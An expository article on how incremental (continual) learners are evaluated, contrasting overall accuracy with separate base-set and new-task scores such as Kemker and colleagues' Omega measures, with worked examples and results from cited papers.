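# Evaluating incremental learners by base-set, new-task and overall accuracy

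## How incremental learners are trained and tested

Incremental learning is the branch of machine learning in which models learn from batches of data that arrive over time. A model should end up able to do what it learned from every batch. Many researchers also call this continual learning or lifelong learning. Most of the work deals with classifiers, programs that take an input such as a photograph and identify its class, for example a species of bird or a kind of vehicle.

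An incrementally trained classifier can score well on a test of all its classes without learning any of the new ones. Suppose it masters one group of classes, then trains on a second group of the same size and learns nothing. It still knows the first group, so it scores 50% on a test covering both. A classifier that masters the second group but forgets the first also scores 50%. *Continual Learning and Catastrophic Forgetting* (van de Ven, Soures and Kudithipudi, 2024) gives this example and calls the first model rigid and the second plastic. If the first group is much larger than the second, the rigid model scores much higher than the plastic one.

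### A base set, then one task after another

Researchers usually create a sequence of batches by splitting an ordinary data set by class. CIFAR-100, for example, contains small photographs in 100 classes, with 500 training and 100 test images per class. In *Prototype Latent World Model Replay for Class-Incremental Learning* (2026), the classes arrive five, ten or twenty at a time. The data that arrives in one step is a task, also called a "session", "phase" or "stage" (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, *Class-Incremental Learning*, 2023). While learning a task, the model has free access only to that task's data. Researchers then test it on images from every class it has been trained on so far.

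The first task is the base set, and it is often much bigger than each later task. Masana, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Class-incremental learning*, split CIFAR-100 into ten equal tasks in some experiments and into a base set of 50 classes followed by ten tasks of five in others. Kemker, McClure and colleagues (2017), in *Measuring Catastrophic Forgetting in Neural Networks*, put half the classes in the base set and added the rest one at a time. For CUB-200, a collection of photographs of 200 bird species, the base set had 100 species. Some researchers also limit the amount of new data. Bhatti, Karakay and colleagues (2025), in *Open Horizons*, gave their models seven classes with full training data, then three more with one, five or ten images each.

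The ban on old data has practical reasons. A robot may lack the storage, privacy law may forbid a hospital to keep patients' records permanently, and retraining a large network from scratch takes time and energy. Even so, van de Ven and colleagues report that practitioners tend to retrain the whole network periodically on all their data.

### Forgetting, stability and plasticity

If an existing network is trained further on only the new images, it forgets much of what it learned about the old classes. Training changes the network's weights (the numbers that determine its output) to reduce the error on the current images. The same weights encode the old classes, and without old images, nothing in the training corrects the damage. McCloskey and Cohen in 1989 and Ratcliff in 1990 found that small networks lost the old material almost at once, even after little training on the new. Some researchers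 in the 1980s had hoped that the many small weight changes would roughly cancel out in their effect on old knowledge. The effect is now called catastrophic forgetting. It happens even when the network has enough capacity for both sets of data, since the same network can learn both if the examples are mixed together.

Masana and colleagues split CIFAR-100 into ten equal tasks and trained a network on each in turn, without any method to reduce forgetting. The network scored 80.7% after the first task and 7.9% on all 100 classes after the tenth. A model that recognised only the ten newest classes, and those perfectly, would have scored 10%. The network behaved roughly like this, assigning images of old classes mostly to the classes of the latest task.

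The opposite extreme is to stop the network from changing. A classifying network has two parts: a backbone, which turns the input into a list of numbers called features, and a head, usually a single layer, which turns the features into one score per class and gains an output for every new class. When Masana and colleagues froze the backbone after the first task and trained only the head, the final score was 5.3%. When they also froze the head's weights for old classes, it was 14.4%. That is better than unrestricted training but still poor, because features learned from the first ten classes do not suit the next ninety. They observed that freezing did much better after a larger or more varied first task.

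The two demands are called stability, the ability to keep what the model has learned, and plasticity, the ability to learn something new. They compete because both depend on the same weights. Large changes to the weights disrupt old knowledge, and small ones leave too little room for new knowledge. The severity of the trade-off depends on the model's starting point. *Gated Adaptation for Continual Learning in Human Activity Recognition* (2026) starts from a backbone already trained extensively on other data. Freezing it reduced forgetting, while accuracy on each task as the model learned it fell modestly, from 96.5% to 93.9%. With small trainable gates added to the network, freezing the backbone roughly halved forgetting on one benchmark and raised final accuracy from 64.9% to 77.7%. Giving up a little plasticity can therefore improve stability considerably, at least where the pre-trained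 features already fit the new data.

Replay is the most widely used remedy for forgetting. The learner keeps a small store of old examples and mixes them into the training data of each new task. In Masana and colleagues' CIFAR-100 experiment, a store of 2,000 images raised the final score from 7.9% to 37.9%. Because the store's size is fixed, the number of images per class falls from 200 after the first ten classes to 20 at the end. *Uniform Herding* (2026) explains that the stored images can also become less representative, because the learner picks them to represent a class well in the backbone's current features, and later training changes those features.

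Many recent methods use no old images. *TAP* (Wang, Zhan and colleagues, 2026) freezes CLIP, a large model pre-trained to match images with text. For each class, it keeps the number of training images, the mean of their features, a measure of the features' spread around that mean, and a description of the class in CLIP's text features. Because CLIP never changes, statistics collected during different tasks stay comparable.

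Few of these scores mean much on their own, since some data sets are hard for any model. Researchers therefore train an offline reference, a model that gets all the data at once. The offline network of Kemker and colleagues reached 62.1% on the 200 bird species. An incremental learner of the same design that scored 55% would have lost about seven points by learning in sequence, and the other 38 points of error would come from the difficulty of telling the birds apart. Papers differ on which offline score to use as the standard. Kemker and colleagues used offline accuracy on the base set, while Masana and colleagues retrained the reference on all data so far at every task.

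### Choosing among all classes or within one task

Two experiments can use the same data in the same order and still set very different tests. Van de Ven, Tuytelaars and Tolias (2022), in *Three types of incremental learning*, illustrate this with a model that learns first about cats and dogs, then about cows and horses. In class-incremental learning the model sees a photograph and must choose among all four animals. In task-incremental learning it also learns which task the photograph belongs to, so it only has to tell a cat from a dog or a cow from a horse. (They describe a further setting, domain-incremental learning, in which the possible answers stay the same and the conditions change, as when a car must drive in new weather.)

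On CIFAR-100 split into ten tasks, plain sequential training reached a final accuracy of 61.43% when the network was given the task identity and 7.71% when it was not. The offline reference, which was not trained sequentially, also scored lower without the task identity, at 49.78% compared with 78.78%.

Part of the explanation is that a blind guess among ten classes is right one time in ten, while a guess among 100 classes is right one time in 100. Training adds a second difficulty, because a class-incremental model must separate cats from cows although no batch of data ever contained both, so it has never had to find the features that distinguish them. Knowing the task removes this second difficulty. It also makes it possible to train a separate small network for each task and switch to the right one at test time. Such a system cannot forget anything, and it scored 76.83% in the CIFAR-100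 experiment, more than several purpose-built methods.

Success in the easier, task-incremental test is therefore weak evidence of success in the harder, class-incremental one. Elastic weight consolidation, which limits changes to the weights most important for old tasks, reached 76.34% accuracy in the task-incremental test but 8.24% in the class-incremental test, barely above plain sequential training. Kemker and colleagues left PathNet out of their class-incremental experiment because its accuracy would have been misleadingly high. PathNet builds a new output layer for every task, and someone has to select the correct layer for each test image, which gives away part of the answer.

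### The accuracy matrix

Testing a model after each task shows when it learned something and when it lost it, which a single score after the last task does not. In *Gradient Episodic Memory for Continual Learning*, Lopez-Paz and Ranzato (2017) proposed testing the model on every task's test images each time it finishes a task. The results go into a matrix, where the entry a(t,i) is the accuracy on task i after training on task t. The invented numbers below describe a rigid learner with a base set of 50 classes and two later tasks of five classes each, where every class has the same number of test images.

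| | Tested on base set (i = 1) | Tested on task 2 (i = 2) | Tested on task 3 (i = 3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| After base set (t = 1) | 90% | | |
| After task 2 (t = 2) | 88% | 10% | |
| After task 3 (t = 3) | 87% | 9% | 8% |

The first column shows base-set accuracy, which falls only from 90% to 88% and then 87%, so the learner has kept nearly all of its original accuracy. The diagonal shows new-task accuracy, measured right after the model learns each task, which is 10% on task 2 and 8% on task 3. Overall accuracy is the accuracy on the test images of all classes so far, and it combines the values in a row. After task 3 it is (50 × 87 + 5 × 9 + 5 × 8) / 60, or about 74%, even though the model has learned almost nothing since the base set. A plastic learner would show the reverse pattern, with high values on the diagonal and a sharp drop down the first column.

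The upper right of the table is empty because a class-incremental classifier has no outputs yet for classes it has not been trained on. Lopez-Paz and Ranzato, who gave their models the task identity, filled in those cells to see whether earlier learning helps with tasks the model has not yet been trained on.

Each accuracy in the table depends on which classes the model may choose among. *A Comprehensive Survey of Continual Learning* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) describes two options. In task-incremental testing, the model chooses among the classes of task i only, and in class-incremental testing, it chooses among all classes up to task t. The class-incremental test gets harder from row to row as classes are added. The model has 50 possible answers for the base-set images at first and 60 at the end, so some of the fall from 90% to 87% may reflect the longer list of answers rather than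 lost knowledge.

The matrix also doesn't capture every sense of forgetting. Its first column gives a version of the oldest test, retention, in which a network learns one task, then a second, and is tested again on the first. In *Does the Adam Optimizer Exacerbate Catastrophic Forgetting?*, Ashley, Ghiassian and Sutton (2021) compared retention with relearning, which measures how much faster a network learns the first task the second time. They trained networks on handwritten digits with four optimisers, the rules that turn errors into weight changes. RMSProp did far better than the other three on retention, but stochastic gradient descent, the simplest of the four, did best on relearning.

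### Counting images or counting classes

Each accuracy in the matrix is itself an average, and there are two common ways to take it. Per-example accuracy gives every test image equal weight. Mean-per-class accuracy works out the accuracy of each class separately and then averages the results, so that every class has equal weight. For C classes, where class c has N_c test images and the model gets r_c of them right:

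per-example accuracy = (r_1 + … + r_C) / (N_1 + … + N_C)

mean-per-class accuracy = (r_1/N_1 + … + r_C/N_C) / C

Suppose a model correctly classifies 90% of the 100 test images in one class and 50% of the 10 test images in another. It gets 90 + 5 = 95 of the 110 images right, so its per-example accuracy is 86.4%. Its mean-per-class accuracy is (90% + 50%) / 2 = 70%. If the smaller class arrived last, the per-example figure barely reflects that the model gets half of that class wrong.

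Per-example accuracy favours models that do well on the classes with the most images, so *Zero-Shot Learning* (2017), an evaluation of methods for recognising classes absent from training, averages accuracy over classes. In *AccentCL* (2026), a classifier of regional accents had a per-example accuracy of 89.7% on recordings from sources not used in training, but a balanced accuracy (the mean over classes) of 79.6%. *Synthetic Image Oversampling for Rare-Class Representation Learning in Deep Facial Phenotyping* (2026), which tests the recognition of ten disorders from photographs of faces, reports both figures because one measures performance on the images as they occur and the other measures performance across disorders.

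CIFAR-100 has 100 test images per class, so accuracy averaged over all test images equals mean-per-class accuracy. CUB-200 has between 11 and 30 test images per species, and Kemker and colleagues followed the custom for that data set by reporting mean-per-class accuracy.

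## The case for judging by overall accuracy

A model that learns ten tasks fills 55 cells of the accuracy matrix, and researchers have to condense them to compare two models. Most use overall accuracy. *iCaRL* (Rebuffi, Kolesnikov and colleagues, 2017) supplied much of the reasoning by listing three properties that an algorithm needs to count as class-incremental. The algorithm must be able to train on a stream in which different classes appear at different times. It must provide, at any time, a competitive classifier for all the classes seen so far. Its memory and computation needs must stay bounded or grow very slowly, which rules out storing every image and retraining from scratch. The second property in effect requires high overall accuracy.

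### One score for the whole classifier

A classifier in use receives images from all its classes, mixed together. Someone who photographs a bird and asks an app for its name does not know whether the app learned that species in the first task or the last, and cares only whether the answer is right. Wang and colleagues formalise this by requiring the learner to minimise, after each task, the probability of a wrong answer on an image drawn from all the classes seen so far. Overall accuracy on a test set estimates one minus that probability, so it measures the learner's objective directly. Base-set accuracy and new-task accuracy each cover only some of the images the app will receive.

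The accuracy of the estimate depends on the mix of test images. CIFAR-100 has the same number of test images for every class, but users of a bird app would send far more photos of sparrows than of rare warblers. Taken strictly, the argument requires test images in the same proportions as the images the classifier will receive in use, which a balanced benchmark does not provide.

Ranking methods also requires a single score, because often one method learns new tasks better while another forgets less. Wu, Wang and Lin (2026), in *From Generic to Dedicated*, compared two ways of averaging a network's weights during training. One gave higher accuracy on each new task but more forgetting, and the other gave the reverse. They then built SPIN, an optimiser that combines the two, and tested it in 11 existing methods on CIFAR-100 split into ten tasks. Replacing plain stochastic gradient descent with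 SPIN raised accuracy after the last task for all 11 methods, from 32.66% to 36.54% on average. Forgetting fell for eight of them and rose for three. For ER-ACE, a replay method among those three, relative forgetting rose from 17.24% to 19.27%, while final accuracy rose from 28.54% to 36.14%. A reader with separate scores for learning and forgetting would have to decide whether the extra learning outweighed the extra forgetting. Final accuracy combines both effects and shows a net gain of 7.6 points.

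One number per experiment also keeps large comparisons readable. Rebuffi and colleagues' method, iCaRL, uses replay and assigns a new image to the class whose stored images have the most similar average features. It also uses distillation, which trains the updated network to reproduce its earlier outputs for old classes. To see what each part contributes, Rebuffi and colleagues tested five variants at five task sizes and reported one score for each of the 25 combinations. Distillation did not help when classes arrived two at a time (57.0% with it, 57.6% without), but it did when they arrived fifty at a time (68.6% against 65.3%). With three accuracies per combination, the table would hold 75 numbers, and the three measures would probably rank some variants differently.

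A measure used to rank incremental learners should penalise both forgetting old classes and failing to learn new ones. Rebuffi and colleagues' experiments suggest that overall accuracy does, at least when tasks are of equal size. They trained networks on CIFAR-100 in batches of ten classes and counted how often each network assigned images of one class to another. A network without protection against forgetting predicted only classes from the last batch, and one with a backbone frozen after the first batch tended to predict classes from that batch. iCaRL's predictions were spread almost evenly over all 100 classes. Both of the other networks had lower overall accuracy than iCaRL.

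Overall accuracy also allows a comparison with the offline reference, which has an accuracy on all the classes but no forgetting to measure and no most recent task. For the network in iCaRL, the offline accuracy was 68.6% on CIFAR-100.

### Final accuracy and average incremental accuracy

Overall accuracy changes after every task, so a single score requires a choice of when to measure it. Let A_t be the overall accuracy after task t, and let T be the number of tasks. Two summaries are common:

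final accuracy = A_T

average incremental accuracy = (A_1 + A_2 + … + A_T) / T

The second comes from the iCaRL paper. Researchers had no agreed way to test class-incremental learners at the time, so Rebuffi and colleagues proposed fixing a random order of classes and testing overall accuracy after each batch. This produces a curve of accuracies. For readers who prefer a single number, they averaged the points on the curve and called the result average incremental accuracy. Each test reuses images from earlier rounds, but the algorithm never receives its test results, so it cannot adapt to them.

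In the invented accuracy matrix above, the rigid learner had an overall accuracy of 90% after the base set, 80.9% after task 2 and 73.9% after task 3. Its final accuracy is therefore 73.9%, and its average incremental accuracy is 81.6%. Final accuracy measures only the classifier that exists at the end of training. Average incremental accuracy takes into account the classifier after every task, which fits the demand for a competitive classifier at any time, for example in a robot that has to keep working while it learns new objects every month.

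Average incremental accuracy is usually higher than final accuracy, because the early tests involve fewer classes and are easier. It is therefore comparable only between methods that learned the same tasks in the same order. Even then, the two scores can rank methods differently. Wang and colleagues compared methods on ImageNet-R, which contains artistic renditions of objects in 200 classes, introduced 20 at a time. ENGINE had the higher average incremental accuracy (86.23%, against 85.88% for HASTEN), but HASTEN had the higher final accuracy (80.83%, against 80.45%). Anyone who wants a single number still has to choose between the two, though the choice seldom changes a ranking much because, as *Revisiting Continual Learning in Language Models* (2026) points out, accuracy on earlier tasks dominates both.

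### A weighted average of the task accuracies

Overall accuracy follows from the entries in one row of the accuracy matrix. Suppose task i has n_i test images and the model, after training on task t, gets r_i of them right. Its accuracy on that task is a(t,i) = r_i / n_i, so r_i = n_i × a(t,i). Overall accuracy is the number of correct answers divided by the number of images:

A_t = (r_1 + … + r_t) / (n_1 + … + n_t)

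Substituting for each r_i gives

A_t = w_1 × a(t,1) + … + w_t × a(t,t), where w_i = n_i / (n_1 + … + n_t)

Overall accuracy is the average of the task accuracies, weighted by each task's share of the test images. This holds only if every a(t,i) was measured with the model choosing among all the classes seen so far. Accuracies from a task-incremental test are usually higher, so their weighted average usually exceeds A_t.

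If a model learns a base set of 20 classes and then two tasks of 10 classes each, with 100 test images per class, the base set has 2,000 test images and the later tasks have 1,000 each. Their weights in overall accuracy are therefore 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25. If the model ends with 80% on the base set, 60% on task 2 and 70% on task 3, its overall accuracy is 0.5 × 80 + 0.25 × 60 + 0.25 × 70 = 72.5%. This is also the share of all test images it classifies correctly, since 1,600 + 600 + 700 = 2,900 out of 4,000.

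The weights set an exchange rate between keeping and learning. In this example, a model can give up one point on the base set for two points on task 3 and keep the same score. To supporters of overall accuracy, this rate is fair because it treats every image alike, and twice as many images come from the base set. (Critics object that a large base set can dominate the total.)

Some researchers weight by classes instead of images. *Two-Way Is Better Than One* (2026) defines final accuracy as the average of the task accuracies, weighted by the number of classes in each task. This makes no difference on CIFAR-100, where every class has the same number of test images. On a data set such as CUB-200, where species have different numbers of test images, class weights should be applied to task accuracies that are themselves averages over classes. The result then equals the mean per-class accuracy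 over all classes seen so far.

Other papers do not weight the task accuracies at all. *Semantic-Guided Dynamic Sparsification for Pre-Trained Model-based Class-Incremental Learning* (2026) defines final accuracy as their plain mean, so a task of five classes counts as much as a base set of 50. For the rigid learner above, the plain mean of 87%, 9% and 8% is 34.7%, less than half its overall accuracy of 73.9%. The two figures agree when all tasks have the same number of test images, which is probably why many papers say little about the difference. *MAEM* (2026), on a method that classifies the nodes of a graph, distinguishes them more carefully than most. It defines both the accuracy on the pooled test nodes of all tasks and the plain mean over tasks, and its main tables give the pooled figure.

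### Why the score became the standard

Masana and colleagues, who compared thirteen methods, made average accuracy their main measure. They defined it as the mean of the task accuracies at one point in time, with a class-weighted version for tasks of different sizes. (In other papers, "average accuracy" means the average over time.) They wanted to compare methods with a single value, and considered two alternatives, forgetting and intransigence, which is a model's inability to learn a new task. Both measures come from task-incremental learning, and Masana and colleagues judged them less useful in the class-incremental setting, where a forgetting measure wrongly includes the effect of having more classes to choose from. Having more classes lowers overall accuracy too, but overall accuracy is still a correct measure of how often the classifier is right, since choosing among all the classes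 is part of its job.

Recent papers still rely on the same two scores. *Beyond Point-wise Neural Collapse* (2026) follows "standard literature" in reporting the average accuracy over time and the accuracy on all classes after the last task. *Semantic-Guided Dynamic Sparsification* traces the pair to Rebuffi and colleagues. *Scalable Class-Incremental Learning Based on Parametric Neural Collapse* (2025) uses average incremental accuracy as its primary metric, on the grounds that the accuracy curve captures the trade-off between learning new knowledge and retaining old.

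Wang and colleagues compared nine methods on nine data sets, splitting each data set once into ten equal tasks and once with half the classes in the base set. Their own method, TAP, had the highest average incremental accuracy and the highest final accuracy in all 18 settings. With equal tasks, its final accuracy averaged 80.55% over the nine data sets, 2.93 points above the strongest rival. With the large base sets, it averaged 80.57%, a lead of 2.95 points. The result is unusually clear, and a practitioner can use it to choose among the nine methods. It does not include any method's accuracy on the base set or on the newest task.

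Researchers can rank methods by overall accuracy and still report more detailed measures. *TypiCore* (2026), on choosing which time-series recordings to label, uses final average accuracy as its "primary summary metric" and also reports forgetting and accuracy on each task just after it is learned. *Structured Affinity for Unsupervised Visual Class-Incremental Memory in Deep Artificial Immune Networks* (2026) uses mean-per-class accuracy over all the classes encountered so far as its primary metric, because old and new classes can differ in difficulty. It also reports accuracy on the first class and on the newest class. Both papers use overall accuracy to decide which method is best and the other measures to help explain why.

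### From a good total to good parts

A ranking by overall accuracy identifies the classifier that gives the most correct answers on the test set. Researchers often draw further conclusions from it. *Semantic-Guided Dynamic Sparsification* reports that its method's lead over rivals grows as tasks accumulate, and takes this as a sign of "superior knowledge retention". The lead would also grow if the method forgot as much as its rivals but learned each new task better, and a curve of overall accuracy can't distinguish the two explanations.

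Luo, Zhou and colleagues (2026) make a similar inference for a task-incremental setting in *KeepLoRA*, describing mean accuracy across tasks as a "holistic measure" of the balance between stability and plasticity. The mean measures the level of performance but cannot show this balance, since a rigid model and a plastic one can have the same mean.

These inferences assume that high overall accuracy implies high accuracy on every task. Because overall accuracy is a weighted average of task accuracies, this is guaranteed only at 100%. Below that, it depends on how methods reach their overall accuracy in practice. The assumption held for iCaRL, which had the highest overall accuracy in its comparison and spread its predictions almost evenly over old and new classes. But the class batches in that comparison were all the same size, and the assumption is harder to defend when half the classes or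 more arrive in the base set.

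## The case for reporting base-set, new-task and overall accuracy separately

When half the classes arrive in the base set and the rest follow one at a time, as in the experiments of Kemker and colleagues, each new class has little effect on overall accuracy. On the bird photographs, the first species after the base set counts for 1/101 of mean-per-class accuracy and the last for 1/200, so a model that gets every image of its newest species wrong loses at most one percentage point. Other researchers measured only new learning, which doesn't show how much a model forgets. Kemker and colleagues noted that the PathNet experiments had shown that it learned later tasks more quickly, but not how well it kept the earlier ones. In their 2018 AAAI paper, they proposed separate scores for new learning, retention of earlier learning and overall accuracy.

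### Three averages over the accuracy matrix

Each score averages one part of the accuracy matrix. Let T be the number of tasks, counting the base set as task 1. As before, a(t,i) is the accuracy on task i after training on task t, and A_t is the overall accuracy after task t. R is the accuracy of an offline reference on the base set.

Ω_base = [a(2,1) + a(3,1) + … + a(T,1)] / [(T − 1) × R]

Ω_new = [a(2,2) + a(3,3) + … + a(T,T)] / (T − 1)

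Ω_all = [A_2 + A_3 + … + A_T] / [(T − 1) × R]

Ω_base averages base-set accuracy over all the later tasks and divides it by the reference, which gives the share of the achievable accuracy that the model still has. Ω_new averages the accuracy on each task right after the model learned it. Ω_all averages overall accuracy and divides it by the reference. It differs from the average incremental accuracy of Rebuffi and colleagues only in that division and in leaving out the first task. All three averages start at the second task because the three accuracies are identical after the base set.

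Kemker and colleagues divided by the reference to make results easier to compare between data sets. A score of 1 means that the learner matched the reference on average. In *FearNet*, Kemker and Kanan (2017) used the same three scores to test a new model and pointed out that scores can exceed 1, for instance if the incremental learner is better protected against overfitting than the offline network.

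Ω_new is a plain accuracy. Dividing it by R would make little sense, because R measures how well an offline model performs on the base classes, and the new classes may be easier or harder. Ω_new is therefore on a different scale from the other two scores.

### Three imagined learners

Suppose a learner trains on a base set of 50 classes and then on five tasks of 10 classes each, so that T = 6. Every class has the same number of test images, and the reference accuracy is 80%.

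Learner 1 keeps 80% accuracy on the base set throughout and gets 0% on every later class, so its Ω_base is 80/80 = 1.00 and its Ω_new is 0. Its Ω_all depends on overall accuracy after each task. After task 2 the test covers 60 classes, and the learner gets 80% on 50 of them and 0% on the other 10, so its overall accuracy is 50 × 80 / 60 = 66.7%. After task 3 there are 70 classes, and overall accuracy is 50 × 80 / 70 = 57.1%. It keeps falling as more classes are added, although the learner's base-set and new-task accuracies stay the same.

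Learner 2 gets every image of the newest task right and every other image wrong, so its Ω_base is 0 and its Ω_new is 1.00. After task 2, its overall accuracy is 10 × 100 / 60 = 16.7%.

Learner 3 gets 60% on every class it has trained on, old or new. Its Ω_base is 60/80 = 0.75, its Ω_new is 0.60, and its overall accuracy is always 60%.

| Overall accuracy | Classes so far | Learner 1 | Learner 2 | Learner 3 |
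|---|---|---|---|---|
| After task 2 | 60 | 66.7% | 16.7% | 60.0% |
| After task 3 | 70 | 57.1% | 14.3% | 60.0% |
| After task 4 | 80 | 50.0% | 12.5% | 60.0% |
| After task 5 | 90 | 44.4% | 11.1% | 60.0% |
| After task 6 | 100 | 40.0% | 10.0% | 60.0% |
| Mean | | 51.7% | 12.9% | 60.0% |
| Ω_all (mean / 80%) | | 0.65 | 0.16 | 0.75 |

Learner 1 scores 1.00 on Ω_base, 0 on Ω_new and 0.65 on Ω_all. The corresponding scores are 0, 1.00 and 0.16 for learner 2, and 0.75, 0.60 and 0.75 for learner 3. On Ω_all, learner 3 leads learner 1 by only 0.10, although learner 1 has learned nothing in five tasks. A learner with 50% accuracy on every class would have an Ω_all of 50/80 = 0.63 and would rank below learner 1. Its Ω_new would be 0.50, compared with 0 for learner 1, so reporting Ω_new separately would show that it had learned more from the new tasks.

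Learner 3 also shows the effect of the different scales. Its Ω_base of 0.75 and its Ω_new of 0.60 both correspond to 60% accuracy, so anyone comparing the two should first multiply Ω_base by the reference. If the new classes are as hard as the base classes, a learner that matches the reference everywhere has an Ω_new of 0.80, so 0.80 is a good result here.

### Reading the scores together

Different combinations of high and low scores point to different failures:

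| Ω_base | Ω_new | Ω_all | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | Low | Middling, or high if the base set is large | The model keeps the base set and learns little afterwards (learner 1) |
| Low | High | Low | The model learns each task and forgets the earlier ones (learner 2) |
| Middling | Middling | Middling | The model balances old and new but stays below the reference on both (learner 3) |
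| Low | High | Fairly high | The model has lost the base set but kept most later tasks, which requires a small base set |
| High | High | Lower, with overall accuracy falling from task to task | The model loses the tasks between the base set and the newest one |
| Low | Low | Low | The model can neither keep nor learn, perhaps because the network is too small or its features do not suit the data |

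Learners 1 and 2 are exaggerations of real models, such as the frozen and the unprotected network that Rebuffi and colleagues tested.

Elskhawy, Lisowska and colleagues (2020), in *Continual Class Incremental Learning for CT Thoracic Segmentation*, used the scores to find out what was wrong with an existing method. Their models learned to outline five organs in chest scans, one at a time, starting with the spinal cord and ending with the oesophagus. They replaced accuracy with the Dice coefficient, which measures the overlap between the predicted and true outlines on a scale from 0 to 1. They also divided all three scores, including Ω_new, by an offline reference. They averaged the results over three training runs.

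| Method | Ω_base | Ω_new | Ω_all | Final Dice coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain sequential training | 0.03 | 0.93 | 0.33 | 0.14 |
| Learning without Forgetting | 1.09 | 0.82 | 0.96 | 0.75 |
| ACLSeg | 1.00 | 0.96 | 0.99 | 0.80 |

Plain sequential training has the profile of learner 2. Learning without Forgetting, which uses distillation to protect accuracy on the old organs, has a nearly perfect Ω_all of 0.96 but the lowest Ω_new of the three, 0.82. Plots for the individual organs confirmed that it did not fully learn the fourth and fifth. Elskhawy and colleagues' method, ACLSeg, gives each organ its own small module next to a shared one. It beats Learning without Forgetting by 0.03 on Ω_all and by 0.14 on Ω_new, so most of its advantage lies in learning new organs. Results on the fifth organ, the oesophagus, are weak evidence, though, because it was hard for every model, including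 the offline reference.

Separate scores can also guide the tuning of a single method. In *Towards Experience Replay for Class-Incremental Learning in Fully-Binary Networks*, Basso-Bert, Molnos and colleagues (2025) studied tiny networks whose weights take only two values, intended for very low-power devices. They report retention (accuracy on the first task), adaptation (accuracy on the current task) and global accuracy. They pre-trained a network on 50 classes of CIFAR-100 and then trained it on five tasks of 10 classes each. When trained only on the new data, it ended at 0.0% on the first of the five tasks, 89.8% on the last and 17.9% overall. The overall figure excludes the 50 pre-training classes and is about a fifth of 89.8%, as expected when a model classifies only one of the five tasks well. A network retrained from random weights at each task on all the data so far scored 66.0%,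 62.9% and 63.9%.

Basso-Bert and colleagues then used replay and changed how much weight training gave to errors on old and new images. Balancing the weights greatly improved final accuracy across the tasks and slightly reduced adaptation. They also compared storing old images with storing the compressed features that the backbone computes from them. When storage was below about 25 megabits, features gave better retention, worse adaptation and higher final accuracy. A designer who saw only the final accuracy would choose features without knowing that they make the model worse at learning new classes.

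Methods that retain the base set equally well can still differ in how well they learn later tasks. *Few-Shot Class-Incremental Learning by Sampling Multi-Phase Tasks* (2022) compares methods on CUB-200 after the last task, with 100 base species and 100 that arrived later with few images each. It reports almost the same base-set accuracy for all of them, but one rival method, CEC, was 5% better than others on the added species. Averaging accuracy over all 200 species halves a difference confined to 100 of them.

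### Objections and variants

People who prefer a single score mainly complain that three scores do not always produce a ranking. Learner 1, for example, beats learner 2 on two scores and loses on the third. Kemker and colleagues themselves averaged Ω_all over their data sets when they summarised which method did best. *Continual Learning with Deep Streaming Regularized Discriminant Analysis* (2023) adopts Ω_all without the other two. The few-shot comparison adds a harmonic mean of base and new accuracy, 2bn / (b + n), which is low whenever either part is low. Learner 1 ends with 80% on the base classes and 0% on the added ones, so its harmonic mean is 0, while the plain mean would be 40%. The harmonic mean makes a ranking possible, but it requires another choice about how to weigh the parts.

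*CLEVA-Compass* (Mundt, Lang and colleagues, 2021) argues that applications of continual learning are too varied for one list of requirements. It provides a chart on which researchers mark which of 15 kinds of measurement they have reported, including memory use, computing time and task order. The chart places "new", "base" and "all" accuracy under per-task measurements, because they show in more detail how each task develops. On this view, the three scores describe a method and need not rank it against others.

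Scores from different papers may not be comparable, because the formula for Ω_new varies. Mundt and colleagues reproduce the original, which does not divide by a reference score. Elskhawy and colleagues divide each organ's score by its offline score, which puts Ω_new on the same scale as Ω_base. *Recent Advances of Foundation Language Models-based Continual Learning* (2024), a survey, prints a version that divides by the base-set reference, although its text describes only Ω_base and Ω_all as normalised. Under the printed formula, learner 3 would have an Ω_new of 0.75 instead of 0.60, and learner 2 would have 1.25.

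Kemker and colleagues expected the scores to be useful beyond classification. If an agent learns Atari games one after another, the first game could serve as the base set, and researchers would check that the agent still plays it well while learning the others. Because each game is scored differently, Kemker and colleagues suggested dividing every result by the best performance of a model that learns that game alone.

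### The tasks in the middle

Ω_base covers the first task and Ω_new covers the latest, so neither measures whether the model still knows the tasks it learned in between. Suppose a fourth learner, in the same setting as before, finishes with 80% on the base set, 80% on the newest task and 0% on the four tasks in between. It matches the reference on the base set and scores well on new classes. Only its overall accuracy, (50 × 80 + 10 × 80) / 100 = 48%, reflects its failure on the other four tasks.

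Averaging over time makes the failure harder to see. If this learner keeps only the base set and the latest task after every task, its overall accuracy is 80.0%, 68.6%, 60.0%, 53.3% and 48.0%. The mean is 62.0%, so Ω_all is 62.0/80 = 0.77. Its three scores, (1.00, 0.80, 0.77), are all higher than learner 3's (0.75, 0.60, 0.75). Yet learner 3 ends with 60% on all 100 classes, while the fourth learner has lost 40 of them completely. Anyone who reports the Ω scores should therefore also give the overall accuracy after each task, or at least after the last.

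With those unaveraged figures, a reader can calculate average accuracy on the middle tasks by multiplying overall accuracy by the number of classes, subtracting the contributions of the base set and the newest task, and dividing by the number of remaining classes. This gives (100 × 48 − 50 × 80 − 10 × 80) / 40 = 0% for learner 4 and 60% for learner 3. Because the result is an average, 40% could mean 40% on each middle task, or 80% on two of them and 0% on the other two.

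Total collapse on the middle tasks is an extreme case, but smaller losses also occur. *Continual Learning through Control Minimization* (2026) examines models that learned handwritten digits in five tasks of two digits each. A version of elastic weight consolidation retained only the last task, with almost no accuracy on the first four. DER++, a replay method, was much more even across the tasks but still lost some accuracy on the intermediate ones. One likely reason is that middle tasks lack the advantages of the first and the last. The backbone's features often suit the first task best, especially if it was large, and the classifier's outputs tend to favour the newest classes, which Masana and colleagues call task-recency bias.

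A simple remedy is to measure final accuracy on all the classes added since the base set, as the few-shot comparison did. The fourth learner gets 10 × 80 / 50 = 16% on these classes, and learner 3 gets 60%. Basso-Bert and colleagues use the standard deviation of per-class accuracy, which they call dispersion. If accuracy is uniform within each group of classes, learner 3 has a dispersion of 0 and the fourth learner 0.39. Their own network that knew only the last task had a dispersion of 0.36. They argue that a model with lower accuracy and lower dispersion can be the better choice if its worst classes do better. *AccentCL* also reports the largest change in accuracy for any single old class, which would reveal a lost class wherever it came in the sequence.

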